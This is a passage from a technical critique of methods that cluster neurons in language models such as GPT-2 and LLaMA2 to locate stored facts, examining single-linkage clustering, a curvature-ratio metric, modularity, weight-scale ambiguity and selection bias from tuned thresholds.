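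A cluster's persistence also depends on neurons outside it. If the weight between A and C were −0.2 instead of −0.1, the two pairs would merge at a distance of 5. The persistence of {A, B} would fall to 3 and that of {C, D} to 1. {C, D} would no longer pass, even though the connection between C and D would be just as strong.

### Single-linkage clustering with an unusual cut

The merging step is an old method called single-linkage clustering. *A new compressed cover tree for k-nearest neighbour search* (2022) formally defines two points as being in the same cluster at scale $s$ if steps of at most $s$ connect them. This is equivalent to merging groups according to the distance between their closest members. B and C can therefore end up in the same cluster at $R=10$ despite their infinite distance, because a step of 2 leads from B to A and a step of 10 leads from A to C.

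The shortest-path distances have no effect on the clusters, because a path is at least as long as each of its links. By the time $R$ reaches the length of the whole path, it has reached the length of every link, so the neurons at the two ends are already in the same cluster. In the example, A and D merge at 10, before $R$ reaches their distance of 14. The clusters therefore depend only on the weights between knowledge neurons in adjacent layers, and a knowledge neuron with no others in the layers next to it always stays alone.

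The method is less usual in how it chooses clusters from the resulting tree of merges. The standard approach stops at one distance, which puts every neuron in exactly one group. Selecting by persistence can pick clusters that exist at different distances, and these may overlap. Suppose neurons A and B merge at distance 1, C joins them at 5, and D joins at 10. Then {A, B} has a persistence of 4 and {A, B, C} has a persistence of 5, so both exceed the cut-off of 2.5. But they aren't independent ways of storing the fact, because suppressing the larger cluster also suppresses the smaller one. The published algorithm has no rule against selecting both.

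Chen and colleagues describe this step in terms of persistent homology, a technique from topology for finding features of data that exist over a wide range of scales. *A Primer on Persistent Homology of Finite Metric Spaces* (2019) confirms that its simplest version, which tracks connected components, is equivalent to single linkage. However, Chen and colleagues' persistence values differ from the usual ones because they start counting when a cluster forms. In ordinary persistent homology, every component's interval begins at zero, as *Fibers of point cloud persistence* (2024) proves.

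Their version is closer to the mergegram, which *The mergegram of a dendrogram and its stability* (2020) defines as the record of when each cluster forms and when it merges. That paper compares two sets of points on a line, {0, 1, 3, 7} and {0, 1, 5, 7}. In both sets, clusters merge at distances of 1, 2 and 4, so ordinary persistence does not distinguish them. But the clusters differ. The first set has {0, 1}, which lasts from 1 to 2, and {0, 1, 3}, from 2 to 4. The second has {0, 1}, which lasts from 1 to 4, and {5, 7}, from 2 to 4. Chen and colleagues' rule would give one candidate for the first set and two for the second.

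To support a claim about stability, Chen and colleagues cite a theorem that small changes in the data cause only small changes in ordinary persistence. The 2020 paper proves a similar, more relevant result for mergegrams. Still, a small change can push a cluster from just above the cut-off to just below it, so the final list of components may not be stable.

### Tests on GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7b

Chen and colleagues used the method on GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7b, with facts from TempLAMA, a set of questions whose answers may change from year to year, such as which team Tom Brady plays for. They also ran experiments with fine-tuning and with misspelt questions, but those depend on whether the method finds genuine components.

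To find out, they suppressed a fact's components one after another and recorded the relative fall in the answer's probability. If any one component is enough to express the fact, the probability should stay high until the last one goes. Chen and colleagues measure this with a number they call the generalized curvature ratio. For a collection of $n$ components, let $\Delta_k$ be the fall after suppressing $k$ of them. Then

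$$\mathrm{GCR}=\frac{|\Delta_n-\mu|}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the partial drops, $\Delta_1$ to $\Delta_{n-1}$. With two components there is only one partial drop, so the standard deviation would be zero, and Chen and colleagues use the plain difference $|\Delta_2-\Delta_1|$ instead.

They compared their method with k-means, hierarchical clustering, their own 2023 search for pairs, and DBSCAN, which groups densely packed points. A dash means the method found no collection of that size.

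| Model and method | Average | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, new method | 26.82 | 45.10 | 58.58 | 14.57 | 10.06 | 19.28 | 13.31 | – |
| GPT-2, hierarchical | 8.71 | 1.37 | 7.36 | 10.78 | 13.78 | 10.25 | – | – |
| GPT-2, k-means | 6.68 | 14.60 | 17.56 | 6.30 | 3.66 | 1.09 | 1.74 | 1.80 |
| GPT-2, DBSCAN | 6.43 | 14.17 | 17.37 | 2.72 | 2.65 | 3.77 | 2.73 | 1.63 |
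| GPT-2, pairs | 1.68 | 1.68 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| LLaMA2, new method | 11.63 | 12.80 | 17.31 | 12.18 | 12.49 | 7.36 | 6.41 | 12.85 |
| LLaMA2, hierarchical | 10.50 | 15.66 | 5.33 | – | – | – | – | – |
| LLaMA2, k-means | 6.18 | 13.30 | 8.73 | 5.19 | 2.76 | 5.15 | 2.60 | 5.55 |
| LLaMA2, DBSCAN | 4.87 | 8.41 | 6.00 | 4.30 | 2.79 | 3.92 | 4.65 | 4.00 |
| LLaMA2, pairs | 2.98 | 2.98 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

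The new method has the highest average on both models. On GPT-2, its score is about three times that of the best alternative, but on LLaMA2 its lead over hierarchical clustering is small, 11.63 to 10.50. Chen and colleagues also report effect sizes (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation). Against hierarchical clustering, the effect size is 1.12 on GPT-2 but only 0.13 on LLaMA2. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, an effect size of 0.13 would mean that a random score for the new method would be higher than a random score for hierarchical clustering about 54% of the time.

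All the differences are statistically significant, with p-values below 0.00001. However, the significance tests refer to 34,963 facts, while the paper describes a dataset of 4,050 unique facts. The yearly question counts from 2010 to 2020 add up to 34,908, so most of the larger total is probably the same facts repeated in different years. These aren't independent observations, and treating them as independent makes the p-values too small.

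In another test, with French questions on LLaMA2, the new method averaged 11.38 and k-means averaged 5.30. The new method did better at every collection size, so its advantage over k-means isn't limited to English.

The comparison doesn't show which part of the method produces its lead. Chen and colleagues don't state which merging rule their hierarchical clustering uses. If it's single linkage, the two methods build the same tree and differ only in which clusters they keep. The new method also filters clusters by the answer's probability, and they don't mention applying this filter to the alternatives. Dividing each fact's knowledge neurons into random groups and applying the same filter would be a useful additional comparison.

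### What the ratio rewards

The ratio can be high even when suppressing all the components does little damage. These invented examples each have three components, so each has two partial drops. The ratios use the population standard deviation, which for two drops is half the difference between them.

| Partial drops | Full drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10.2% | 13% | 29 |
| 5% and 15% | 60% | 10 |
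| 10% and 20% | 30% | 3 |
| 15.4% and 15.6% | 7.3% | 82 |

The second row looks much more like degeneracy than the first, because the answer loses most of its probability only when the last component is removed. But the first row scores nearly three times as high, because its partial drops are almost identical and the ratio divides by their standard deviation. If the two partial drops were exactly equal, the ratio would be infinite. A few facts with nearly equal partial drops could dominate an average, especially for collections of three components, where the standard deviation depends on only two numbers. The new method's highest score, 58.58, is for collections of this size.

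In the last row, suppressing the whole collection does less damage than suppressing part of it, which is the opposite of what the definition requires. The ratio is still very high because it ignores the sign of the difference.

The third row is a useful benchmark because its ratio is 3 even though its three components each contribute 10 points and don't back each other up at all. In general, $n$ equal contributions that simply add up give a ratio of $\sqrt{3n/(n-2)}$, which falls from 3 for three components to 2 for eight. On GPT-2, k-means and DBSCAN score between 1.09 and 3.77 for collections of five or more components, so their components may do little more than add up. The new method never scores below 6.41 with three or more components. This is some evidence of a sudden final drop, although a few extreme facts could also have raised its averages.

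Another problem is that the overall averages combine two different quantities. Larger collections are scored by a ratio, which has no unit, but collections of two components are scored by a plain difference in percentage points. Writing the drops as fractions would change 45.10 to 0.451 and lower the new method's GPT-2 average from 26.82 to 19.38, even though the results would be the same.

However, this doesn't explain the new method's lead. Without the collections of two components, it averages 23.16 on GPT-2, compared with 10.54 for hierarchical clustering. On LLaMA2 the averages become 11.43 and 5.33, although hierarchical clustering's average comes from a single collection size. The two methods were close on LLaMA2 largely because hierarchical clustering scored high on collections of two components, where k-means also did slightly better than the new method.

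### The drops behind the ratios

The size of the drops is easier to interpret than the ratio. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, list the average fall in the answer's probability after partial and full suppression. For two components, the differences between these figures match the new method's scores in the 2025 paper, 45.10 and 12.80. These are the results for the new method:

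| Components | GPT-2, partial | GPT-2, full | LLaMA2, partial | LLaMA2, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.9% | 53% | 2.8% | 15.6% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 44% | 4.3% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 12% | 92% | 6.4% | 37.4% |
| 5 | 11% | 53% | 8.4% | 49.9% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 32% | 9.8% | 29.6% |

The GPT-2 results are as one would expect if the components could compensate for one another. Across all sizes, suppressing some components lowered the probability by 9.32% on average, and suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.60%. For k-means, the drops were 34.42% and 38.86%, so most of the drop occurred before the last component was suppressed.

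The results for LLaMA2 are weaker. With two components, full suppression lowered the answer's probability by only 15.6%, which would take a probability of 0.50 to about 0.42, still above the filter's cut-off of 0.3. The model would still express the fact fairly well with neither component active, although the definition requires it to fail. The partial drops are small, but this is less meaningful if the full drop is small too.

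In the preprint, the search for pairs had an average full drop of just 0.9% on GPT-2, although it is supposed to select neurons that do substantial damage when suppressed together. This raises doubts about how well the comparison reproduced the 2023 method. The new method's average full drop on LLaMA2 with 12 components was 125.5%, but a relative fall can't exceed 100%. It is calculated as $(b-a)/b$, where $b$ is the probability before suppression and $a$ is the probability afterwards, which can't be negative.

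Both versions of the paper also exclude facts with a change of more than 900, to remove facts that the model didn't know in the first place. Only a rise could be that large, such as a probability going from 0.01 to 0.11, which is an increase of 1,000%. Some rises may therefore have counted as damage, although the preprint also reports negative drops, so the calculation can't have ignored the sign everywhere.

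If the figures for two components are right, they imply a positive interaction. On GPT-2, suppressing one component lowered the probability by 7.9% on average, so two separate effects would add up to 15.8%, but suppressing both lowered it by 53%. The excess is 37.2 percentage points, compared with 10 on LLaMA2. Either component may be able to take over from the other. But Chen and colleagues report only probabilities, and softmax can make additive contributions look as if one component is backing up the other.

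## Why can a cluster in the network graph fail to be a working unit?

A clustering algorithm uses only the graph that researchers give it. It may group neurons that are close together in the graph but have no shared function in the model, and it may put neurons that do work together into different clusters. This can happen because the graph's links omit or misrepresent how the neurons affect one another. Even when the graph is accurate, the algorithm can return groups that correspond to nothing in the model.

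### Missing connections

Because all layers share the residual stream, a neuron in layer 3 can act directly on a neuron in layer 20, whatever the neurons in between do. Neuronal topology clustering misses this connection because it computes direct distances only between adjacent layers. It can link layer 3 to layer 20 only through a path with at least one of the fact's knowledge neurons in each of the 16 layers in between. If one of those layers has none, the distance is infinite. In a model with 32 layers, such as LLaMA2-7b, only 31 of the 496 pairs of layers are adjacent, so the method ignores most of the direct connections that could exist.

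For example, the six neurons that make the word after "an" begin with a vowel are in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. If the method were applied only to these six, it could join those in layers 12, 13 and 14 but would leave the other three isolated. It would therefore miss that the neurons in layers 5 and 14 can largely replace each other, which is the kind of relationship it is supposed to find.

Another problem is that the method treats neurons in the same layer as infinitely far apart, even though neurons can do a job together without being connected. The 28 neurons that other researchers linked to addition in Llama-3.1-8B are all in layer 18, so the method could group them only through neurons in layers 17 and 19.

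Chen and colleagues also don't explain how they compute the connection weight between adjacent layers, and the definition in their 2024 preprint doesn't specify it either. The obvious candidate is the dot product of one neuron's output vector and the other's input vector, but in LLaMA2-7b this gives two values for each connection, and the clusters may depend on which one the method uses.

One remedy is to compute the dot product for every pair of neurons in different layers, which makes paths unnecessary for direct effects. Chen and colleagues instead suggest multiplying the weights along a path rather than adding distances, which would better reflect how a signal fades. Two successive weights of 0.1 pass on about 0.01 of a signal, but their distances add up to 20, the same as for a single weight of 0.05. However, the path would still have to run through knowledge neurons, so the direct connection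 from layer 3 to layer 20 would be missing.

### Arbitrary strengths

In a gated MLP, the strength of a connection depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling a gated neuron's linear input vector $u$ and halving its output vector $v$ changes nothing, and the same is true for any factor $c$ other than zero:

$$\mathrm{Swish}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)\,v=\mathrm{Swish}(g\cdot x)\,(cu\cdot x)\,\frac{v}{c}.$$

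Suppose neurons A, B and C are in three successive layers, and we compute connections from output vectors and linear input vectors. Rescaling B multiplies the connection from A to B by $c$ and divides the connection from B to C by $c$.

| $c$ | A to B | B to C | Distance A–B | Distance B–C | First to merge | Persistence of that pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | A and B | 0.5 |
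| 1/4 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0.25 | B and C | 1.75 |

The two versions of the model give the same output for every text, but the clustering differs. A suitable choice of $c$ can make either pair merge first and the resulting cluster last for any desired length. Using the gate vector $g$ instead doesn't solve the problem, because the connection from B to C would still change.

This objection applies to LLaMA2-7b but not in the same form to GPT-2, whose neurons have a single input vector and an activation function whose output isn't proportional to its input. Training also makes the scale less arbitrary, because a penalty on large weights favours the $c$ that minimises $c^2|u|^2+|v|^2/c^2$, which gives the two vectors equal length. Trained models are therefore unlikely to contain neurons with very different scales for no reason, but the resulting scale may not be the right one for clustering.

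Normalization removes the ambiguity by dividing each neuron's linear input vector by its length and multiplying the neuron's output vector by that same length. If B's input vector originally has length 2 and those of A and C already have length 1, the connections become 1 and 2. The version with $c=1/4$ gives the same connections after normalization, so B and C merge first in both cases.

But we could just as well give every output vector length 1. If the output vectors of A and B originally have length 2 and C's has length 1, the connections become 2 and 0.5, and A and B merge first. Each normalization gives consistent clusters, but the clusters differ between the two. A better-motivated choice might be to measure how much of the variation in B's input comes from A. This doesn't depend on $c$, but it requires running the model on text, so the graph can no longer be computed from the weights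 alone.

Measures of similarity face the same problem and have a simpler remedy. Lange and colleagues divide the similarity of two units by the square root of the product of their similarities to themselves:

$$\hat S_{ij}=\frac{S_{ij}}{\sqrt{S_{ii}S_{jj}}}.$$

If the covariance of A and B is 3 and their variances are 4 and 9, their normalized similarity is 3/6 = 0.5. Doubling B's activation raises the covariance to 6 and B's variance to 36, so the similarity is still 6/12 = 0.5. Lange and colleagues introduced normalization mainly to stop a few highly variable units from dominating, but they also kept the raw versions because the size of a unit's activity might be meaningful. The case for normalizing is stronger for gated neurons.

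Shilov and colleagues score neurons by activation times gradient. This score needs no correction for scale, because rescaling a neuron multiplies its activation by $c$ and divides its gradient by $c$, leaving the product unchanged. Two of the activation scores they tried are also unaffected by scale, but they covered about as few prompts as raw activation. This suggests that arbitrary scale isn't the main reason activation alone did so badly.

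### Signs and inputs

Using the absolute value of a connection hides whether one neuron activates another or suppresses it. Suppose neuron A raises neuron B's input by 3 and neuron C lowers it by 3. Both are at a distance of 1/3 from B, so all three form a tight cluster, although A and C have opposite effects on B. If B promotes the right answer, removing A will make that answer less likely and removing C will make it more likely. Removing both may change nothing, which would make the cluster look unimportant even though A and C each affect the answer.

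Chen and colleagues report in their preprint on neuronal topology clustering that suppressing some sets of components raised the answer's probability. They suggest that the remaining components more than compensated, but the probability would also rise if the suppressed neurons had been working against the answer.

Keeping the minus signs is not enough for gated neurons, because reversing both $u$ and $v$ changes the sign of every connection that uses them but not what the neuron does. The sign of a whole path is more informative. If the connections are 2 from A to B and −1 from B to C, their product is −2. Reversing B changes them to −2 and 1, and the product is still −2. If A also has a direct connection of 3 to C, its direct and indirect effects on C oppose each other as long as B's gate is open.

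Whether the gate is open depends on the text. Suppose A has an activation of 1 and a connection of weight 2 to B's linear input vector. If B's gate input is 3, the Swish function turns it into 2.86, and A raises B's activation by 5.7. If the gate input is −4, Swish gives −0.07, and A lowers B's activation by 0.14. The same weight then has an effect about 40 times weaker and in the opposite direction. If A has an activation of 0 on a prompt, its connection to B has no effect, however strong it is.

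Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of this in an appendix. Their distances ignore signs, activation patterns and all neurons other than knowledge neurons, and they propose context-dependent distances as future work. The method does cluster only neurons that already have high attribution scores for the fact, so most of them probably do something on the relevant prompt. But two neurons may both matter for an answer even if the connection between them does not.

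Yu and Ananiadou multiply each connection's weight by the sending neuron's activation. One can also estimate each connection's effect on a particular prompt. Either way, the graph describes what happened on that prompt. A cluster would have to appear again on other prompts about the same fact to support the claim that it is a lasting part of the model.

### Chaining

Single linkage can join neurons through a chain of intermediates even when they have little to do with each other, a problem called chaining. Suppose five knowledge neurons, A to E, are in successive layers, with distances of 4, 5, 4 and 5 between neighbours, and the next nearest neuron is 20 away.

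A merges with B and C merges with D at 4, and all five neurons merge at 5. Each pair therefore has a persistence of 1, while the whole chain has a persistence of 15. The cut-off is half of 15, so neuronal topology clustering would keep the chain and discard the pairs. But the weights along the chain are 0.25, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2, and their product is 0.0025. Ignoring the neurons' nonlinear functions, a change in A's activation would have almost no effect on E through this chain.

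A general-purpose neuron connected to two groups with different functions can also join them into one cluster. The "always on" neurons are obvious candidates. Shilov and colleagues removed them only after forming the communities, so these neurons could still influence which others were grouped together.

The usual remedy is complete linkage, which merges clusters based on the distance between their farthest members. In the example, C and D would merge at 4, E would join them at 9, and A and B would stay separate from these three until 18. But when distances within a layer are infinite, a cluster built with complete linkage can't contain more than one neuron per layer.

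But chaining isn't always a mistake, because neurons from successive steps in recalling a fact, such as those for "Texas" and "Austin", may belong to one mechanism. Researchers can't tell such a mechanism from an accidental chain using the graph alone. Removing neurons from the two ends of the chain, separately and together, would be more informative.

### Groups in random graphs

Many community-detection methods look for the division of a graph with the highest modularity, a score that compares the links inside the groups with what one would expect by chance:

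$$Q=\sum_c\left(e_c-a_c^2\right).$$

Here $e_c$ is the share of all links that lie inside group $c$, and $a_c$ is the share of link ends that belong to its members. A value of zero means the groups contain no more links than expected, and the maximum is just below 1.

A network can have high modularity without containing real groups. A ring of 100 neurons, each linked to its two neighbours, is the same everywhere, so there is no natural place to divide it. But if it is cut into ten arcs of ten neurons, each arc contains 9% of the links and 10% of the link ends, so the modularity is 10 × (0.09 − 0.10²) = 0.8.

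Random links can have the same effect. Suppose 100 neurons are paired at random and each is linked only to its partner. Grouping each neuron with its partner gives a modularity of 0.98. If the 50 groups had been chosen before the links were drawn, the expected modularity would have been about zero. The formula corrects for chance when the division is fixed in advance, but a clustering algorithm uses the links to choose the division.

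In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004) showed by calculation and simulation that random graphs have modularity because of chance fluctuations. So do randomly generated scale-free networks, in which a few nodes have very many links. They argue that researchers must account for this before calling a network's modularity statistically significant.

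The standard safeguard is to compare the graph with random versions of itself, as Filan and colleagues did by shuffling weights. For correlation graphs, shuffling the links isn't enough. If neuron A has a correlation of 0.9 with B, and B has the same correlation with C, then the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. Correlation graphs therefore contain many triangles even if the neurons form no distinct groups, and shuffling the links destroys most of these triangles. It would be fairer to generate random activations with similar overall properties and build the comparison graph from their correlations.

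Another option is to test whether the groups help explain how the links arose. One fits a statistical model in which the probability of a link depends on the two neurons' groups, then checks whether it explains the graph better than a model without groups, after a penalty for its extra complexity. A positive result would show only that the links have a pattern, not that the neural network uses each group as a unit.

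### Small groups that disappear

Modularity can also hide real groups, particularly small ones in a large graph. Let $l_{AB}$ be the number of links between two groups, $d_A$ and $d_B$ the numbers of link ends in each, and $m$ the number of links in the whole graph. Merging the groups raises the modularity if

$$l_{AB}>\frac{d_A d_B}{2m}.$$

For example, a graph might contain two groups of five neurons, with each neuron linked to the other four in its group. A single link joins the two groups, and neither has any other outside links. Each group therefore has ten internal links and 21 link ends. If the whole graph has 100 links, the right-hand side is 441/200, or about 2.2, so one link is too few to merge the groups. If the graph has 1,000 links, the right-hand side is about 0.22, so the groups merge even though their own links are the same.

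Clustering by modularity can merge small groups into larger ones, a problem called the resolution limit. This matters for facts because the groups that store them, if they exist, may consist of a handful of neurons in a model with hundreds of thousands. The limit doesn't affect neuronal topology clustering, which doesn't use modularity and clusters only one fact's knowledge neurons.

The fixed penalty $\gamma$ that Shilov and colleagues use avoids the problem. Merging the two groups of five would create 25 new pairs and gain one link, so it would improve the score only if $\gamma$ were below 0.04, regardless of the graph's size. But researchers must choose $\gamma$, and no single value suits every group. In Shilov and colleagues' experiments, the best single value produced communities that explained at least one layer's contribution on 5.7% of prompts, compared with 10.3% for six values together.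 Some of the increase may come from having more communities to try, but it also fits with groups of different sizes appearing at different values of $\gamma$.

### Neurons with several jobs

Most clustering methods put each neuron in only one group. Suppose neurons A, B and S work together on one fact, and C, D and S on another. The links from S to C and D have a weight of 6 each, and the links S–A, S–B, A–B and C–D have a weight of 5 each. If a division's score is the total link weight within its groups minus 3 for each pair of neurons in the same group, the best division is {A, B} and {C, D, S}, which scores 10 but leaves A and B without S. Moving S to the first group would give 8, and putting all five together would give 2.

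Clustering puts S with the neurons to which it has slightly stronger links, so the group for the first fact loses S. This can also make an ablation test misleading. If any one of A, B and S is enough to produce the first answer, S still produces it after {A, B} is removed, and the group appears unnecessary.

Shilov and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method. Pooling the results for different values of $\gamma$ allows some overlap, but each division still has the same restriction. They regard overlapping communities as a natural next step.

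The formula that Lange and colleagues use allows a unit to belong 45% to one group and 55% to another, but not fully to both, because the shares must add up to 100%. A neuron fully involved in two facts would therefore count as half a member of each group. Neuronal topology clustering handles this case better because it analyses each fact separately, so the same neuron can appear in the results for any number of facts.

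### Do communities matter for learning?

Clusters with clear boundaries in a graph may not have separate functions. Lange and colleagues cite an earlier finding that network modules with extremely few connections between them don't always process separate information. So researchers have to test whether the groups affect what a model does or learns.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, ran such a test on three related models (Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna). The nodes in their graph are whole weight matrices, which they call modules, rather than neurons. Each layer has seven modules, four in the attention part and three in the MLP.

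To link the modules, they started with 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and a list of 53 skills, such as working memory, planning and empathy. ChatGPT 3.5 labelled the questions with the skills they required. For each question set, the researchers pruned the model by removing the weights that seemed least important for those questions. A module's importance for a question set is the share of its weights that remain, reduced according to how much the pruning changed the model's accuracy. If 80% of the weights remain and accuracy changes by ten percentage points, the importance is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

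The researchers combined these figures into a skill profile for each module and linked two modules strongly if both scored highly on the same skills. They then ran Louvain, a widely used community-detection algorithm, 100 times and merged the results. Repeating the runs reduces the effect of the algorithm's randomness, but it doesn't remove chance patterns in the graph. With the 50 random pairs, for example, every run would return the same meaningless groups.

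The communities had significantly different skill profiles, as expected, because the links came from those profiles. They were also poorly separated. Most modules had a participation coefficient between 0.6 and 1. This measure is 0 if all of a module's links stay within one community, 0.5 if they are split equally between two, and 0.75 if split equally among four.

For the main test, Bhandari and colleagues matched each community with question sets that required its typical skills, then fine-tuned (further trained) the models on those questions. They changed only the community's modules in one condition, an equal number of randomly chosen modules in another, and all the modules in a third. If the communities were specialised for their skills, training them should have worked better than training random modules.

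Training a community of modules did not give significantly different accuracy from training random modules, and training all the modules gave the best results in all three models. The communities' weights changed more than those of the random modules, but without a clear gain in accuracy. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is distributed and that people who fine-tune models should not rely on rigid assignments of skills to modules.

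The random modules were a demanding comparison. Each was the same type as the module it replaced and only one or two layers away, so it may have been able to learn much the same thing. The experiment also has limited relevance to small groups of neurons, because a single module in a model of this size contains about 17 to 45 million weights, and a specialised group of ten neurons could easily go unnoticed inside it.

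Fine-tuning also tests what a set of weights can learn rather than what it already does. A community might be essential for a skill in the original model even if other modules could learn that skill equally well. Checking this would require removing the community from the original model and comparing the damage with that caused by removing matched random modules.

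## How can cluster boundaries be fitted to the data they are meant to explain?

A clustering algorithm can find convincing groups even in a random graph, because it chooses the groups after seeing the links. A similar problem arises when researchers test a cluster on the same prompts they used to find it. If they choose the neurons whose removal does the most damage on ten prompts, removing the cluster will do a lot of damage on those prompts, whether or not it matters for the fact in general.

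Statisticians call it double dipping when researchers use the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) trace concerns about the practice to the 1940s and note that it is still common in neuroscience, genomics and ecology.

### The best of ten groups

Suppose researchers remove ten groups of neurons one at a time, and each removal lowers the answer's probability by 10 percentage points on average across all possible wordings of the question. The researchers test only a few wordings, so the average drop they measure for each group can differ from 10 points. A model gives the same probabilities every time it runs on the same prompt, so this error comes only from the choice of wordings. If the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the largest of the ten measured drops will be about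 17.7 points on average. On new wordings, the expected drop for that group is 10 points, the same as for the other nine.

| Groups tested | Expected drop for the best-looking group | Its expected drop on new wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 points | 10 points |
| 2 | 12.8 points | 10 points |
| 10 | 17.7 points | 10 points |
| 100 | 22.5 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 26.2 points | 10 points |

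Using four times as many wordings would halve the noise, and the best of ten would then show 13.8 points.

If the groups really differ, part of the best-looking group's lead is real. Suppose the true drops also vary around 10 points with a standard deviation of 5. The best-looking of ten groups then shows a drop of 20.9 points and should show 15.4 on new wordings, so it keeps half of its lead over the average.

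Neufeld and colleagues simulated this kind of selection with 90% confidence intervals, ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. When the candidates didn't differ at all, the interval for the apparent winner contained its true value in less than 1% of the simulations. The rate rose to 78% with moderate differences and 89% with large ones, because the apparent winner is then nearly always the real one. Double dipping is therefore most harmful when the evidence is weak. If removing a cluster changes nearly every relevant prediction, a new test would probably show the effect again, but it might not if the removal only lowers a probability by a few points.

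### Clustering creates differences

Clustering can mislead even if researchers don't select the best of several results. Neufeld, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, simulated 500 cells with five genes each, drawing every cell from the same distribution. They split the cells into two clusters with k-means and tested whether each gene's activity differed between the clusters. All five p-values were small, although there was only one kind of cell. K-means had split the cells to make the clusters as different as possible, but the test assumed the split was chosen beforehand.

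The same would happen with neurons. Suppose 500 neurons have random activations on a prompt, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Splitting them at the median gives two halves whose averages differ by about 1.6. Any difference above about 0.18 would be significant in a standard test. On a new prompt with new random activations, the expected difference between the same two halves is zero.

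### Trying several settings

Researchers also use the data when they try several settings and keep the one that works best. If each try has a probability $\alpha$ of giving a false positive and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one false positive in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^k .$$

For nine tries at 5%, this is 37%.

The chance of at least one false positive is lower if the tries are positively correlated. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (Rubin, 2024) cites a simulation of three tests, one on each of two correlated measurements and one on their average. At least one test gave a false positive 9.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for three independent tests.

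Neighbouring values of a threshold usually give very similar results, since any cluster that passes a cut-off of 0.35 also passes one of 0.30. If all nine settings always produced the same result, the false-positive rate would still be 5%. But researchers often adjust more than one threshold. Trying five values of one and nine of another gives 45 combinations, and 45 independent tests would give a 90% chance of at least one false positive.

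### The thresholds in neuronal topology clustering

Chen and colleagues adjusted three thresholds in their search for sets of neurons that can each express a fact:

| Threshold | Values tried | Value chosen | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence, as a share of the highest | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.5 | Best balance between sensitivity and specificity |
| Answer's probability with the cluster active | 0.1 to 0.5, in steps of 0.05 | 0.3 | Most consistent results across datasets |
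| Change in probability that excludes a fact | 500 to 1,500 | 900 | Removes outliers without losing much data |

The first two can determine how many components a fact appears to have. Suppose a fact has four candidate clusters with persistences of 10, 6.5, 4.5 and 3.5, which give the answer probabilities of 0.45, 0.32, 0.22 and 0.12. The number of components is then:

| Persistence multiplier | Probability cut-off 0.1 | Probability cut-off 0.3 | Probability cut-off 0.5 |
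|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The persistence cut-off is half of the highest persistence found, so the most persistent cluster always passes, even if the neurons' connections are random. Making every distance a thousand times longer wouldn't change which clusters pass. Only the probability cut-off can lead to the conclusion that a fact has no components.

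But Chen and colleagues also use the answer's probability to judge the result. Suppose a fact's knowledge neurons form exactly two components, A and B, so leaving only A active is the same as suppressing B. The filter keeps A only if the answer's probability is at least 0.3 in this state, and the degeneracy test measures how far the probability has fallen in the same state. If the probability started at 0.40 and A passes the filter, the fall can be at most 25%.

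The small drops after partial suppression, which the curvature ratio uses, are therefore partly a result of the selection. The filter doesn't guarantee a large drop when all the components are suppressed, so the drop of roughly 40% to 60% that Chen and colleagues report is better evidence.

The competing methods may not have had the same advantage, since Chen and colleagues don't mention filtering those methods' clusters. Without a filter, a method will keep some clusters that can't produce the answer, which makes large partial drops more likely even if its clusters are otherwise just as good. Chen and colleagues also don't describe tuning the other methods' settings, such as the number of centres in k-means.

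They report no held-out facts for the degeneracy test. They used paraphrased questions only to test what the models had learned from fine-tuning. Their French questions were new data, which could in principle show that the thresholds aren't specific to English. However, the method forms new clusters for every fact, so results on a new dataset don't show that any particular cluster would pass a test on other wordings.

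The third threshold is meant to exclude facts the model never learned, but the answer's probability before suppression would identify these directly. Suppose two answers both start at 0.02. If suppression raises one to 0.25, a change of 1,150%, a threshold of 900% excludes that fact and a threshold of 1,500% keeps it. If suppression lowers the other to 0.01, every threshold keeps it, although the model had learned this fact no better. The rule therefore removes cases in which suppressing the components made the answer more likely, which are evidence against the method. Chen and colleagues don't report how many facts they excluded.

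### How much did the tuning matter?

Chen and colleagues say they chose their settings mainly from experience and adjusted them in light of the results, which they defend as usual in experimental papers. The practice is indeed common, and by listing the ranges they tried, they let readers judge the risk that the settings were fitted to the data. Consistency across datasets is also a sensible criterion, because a setting that suits one dataset by luck is unlikely to suit several. But they don't report results for the settings they rejected, so readers can't check how consistent the results were.

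The reason for the persistence multiplier is harder to accept. Sensitivity is the share of true components that a method finds, and specificity is the share of false ones that it rejects. Calculating either requires a list of the true components, which nobody has.

Still, luck in choosing among nine probability cut-offs is unlikely to explain the method's whole lead. Chance variation in an average over 4,050 independent facts is about 1/64 of the standard deviation between facts, so picking the best of nine such averages would raise the method's score by about 0.02 standard deviations. Its lead over hierarchical clustering was 1.12 standard deviations on GPT-2 and 0.13 on LLaMA2.

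The facts aren't fully independent, because they belong to only nine relations. But even if each relation counted as a single observation, the expected gain from luck would be at most about 0.5 standard deviations. That could explain the lead on LLaMA2 but less than half of the lead on GPT-2.

Filtering by the answer's probability is the more serious problem because it happens separately for each fact and always favours small partial drops. Averaging over thousands of facts therefore doesn't remove this bias the way it removes random errors.

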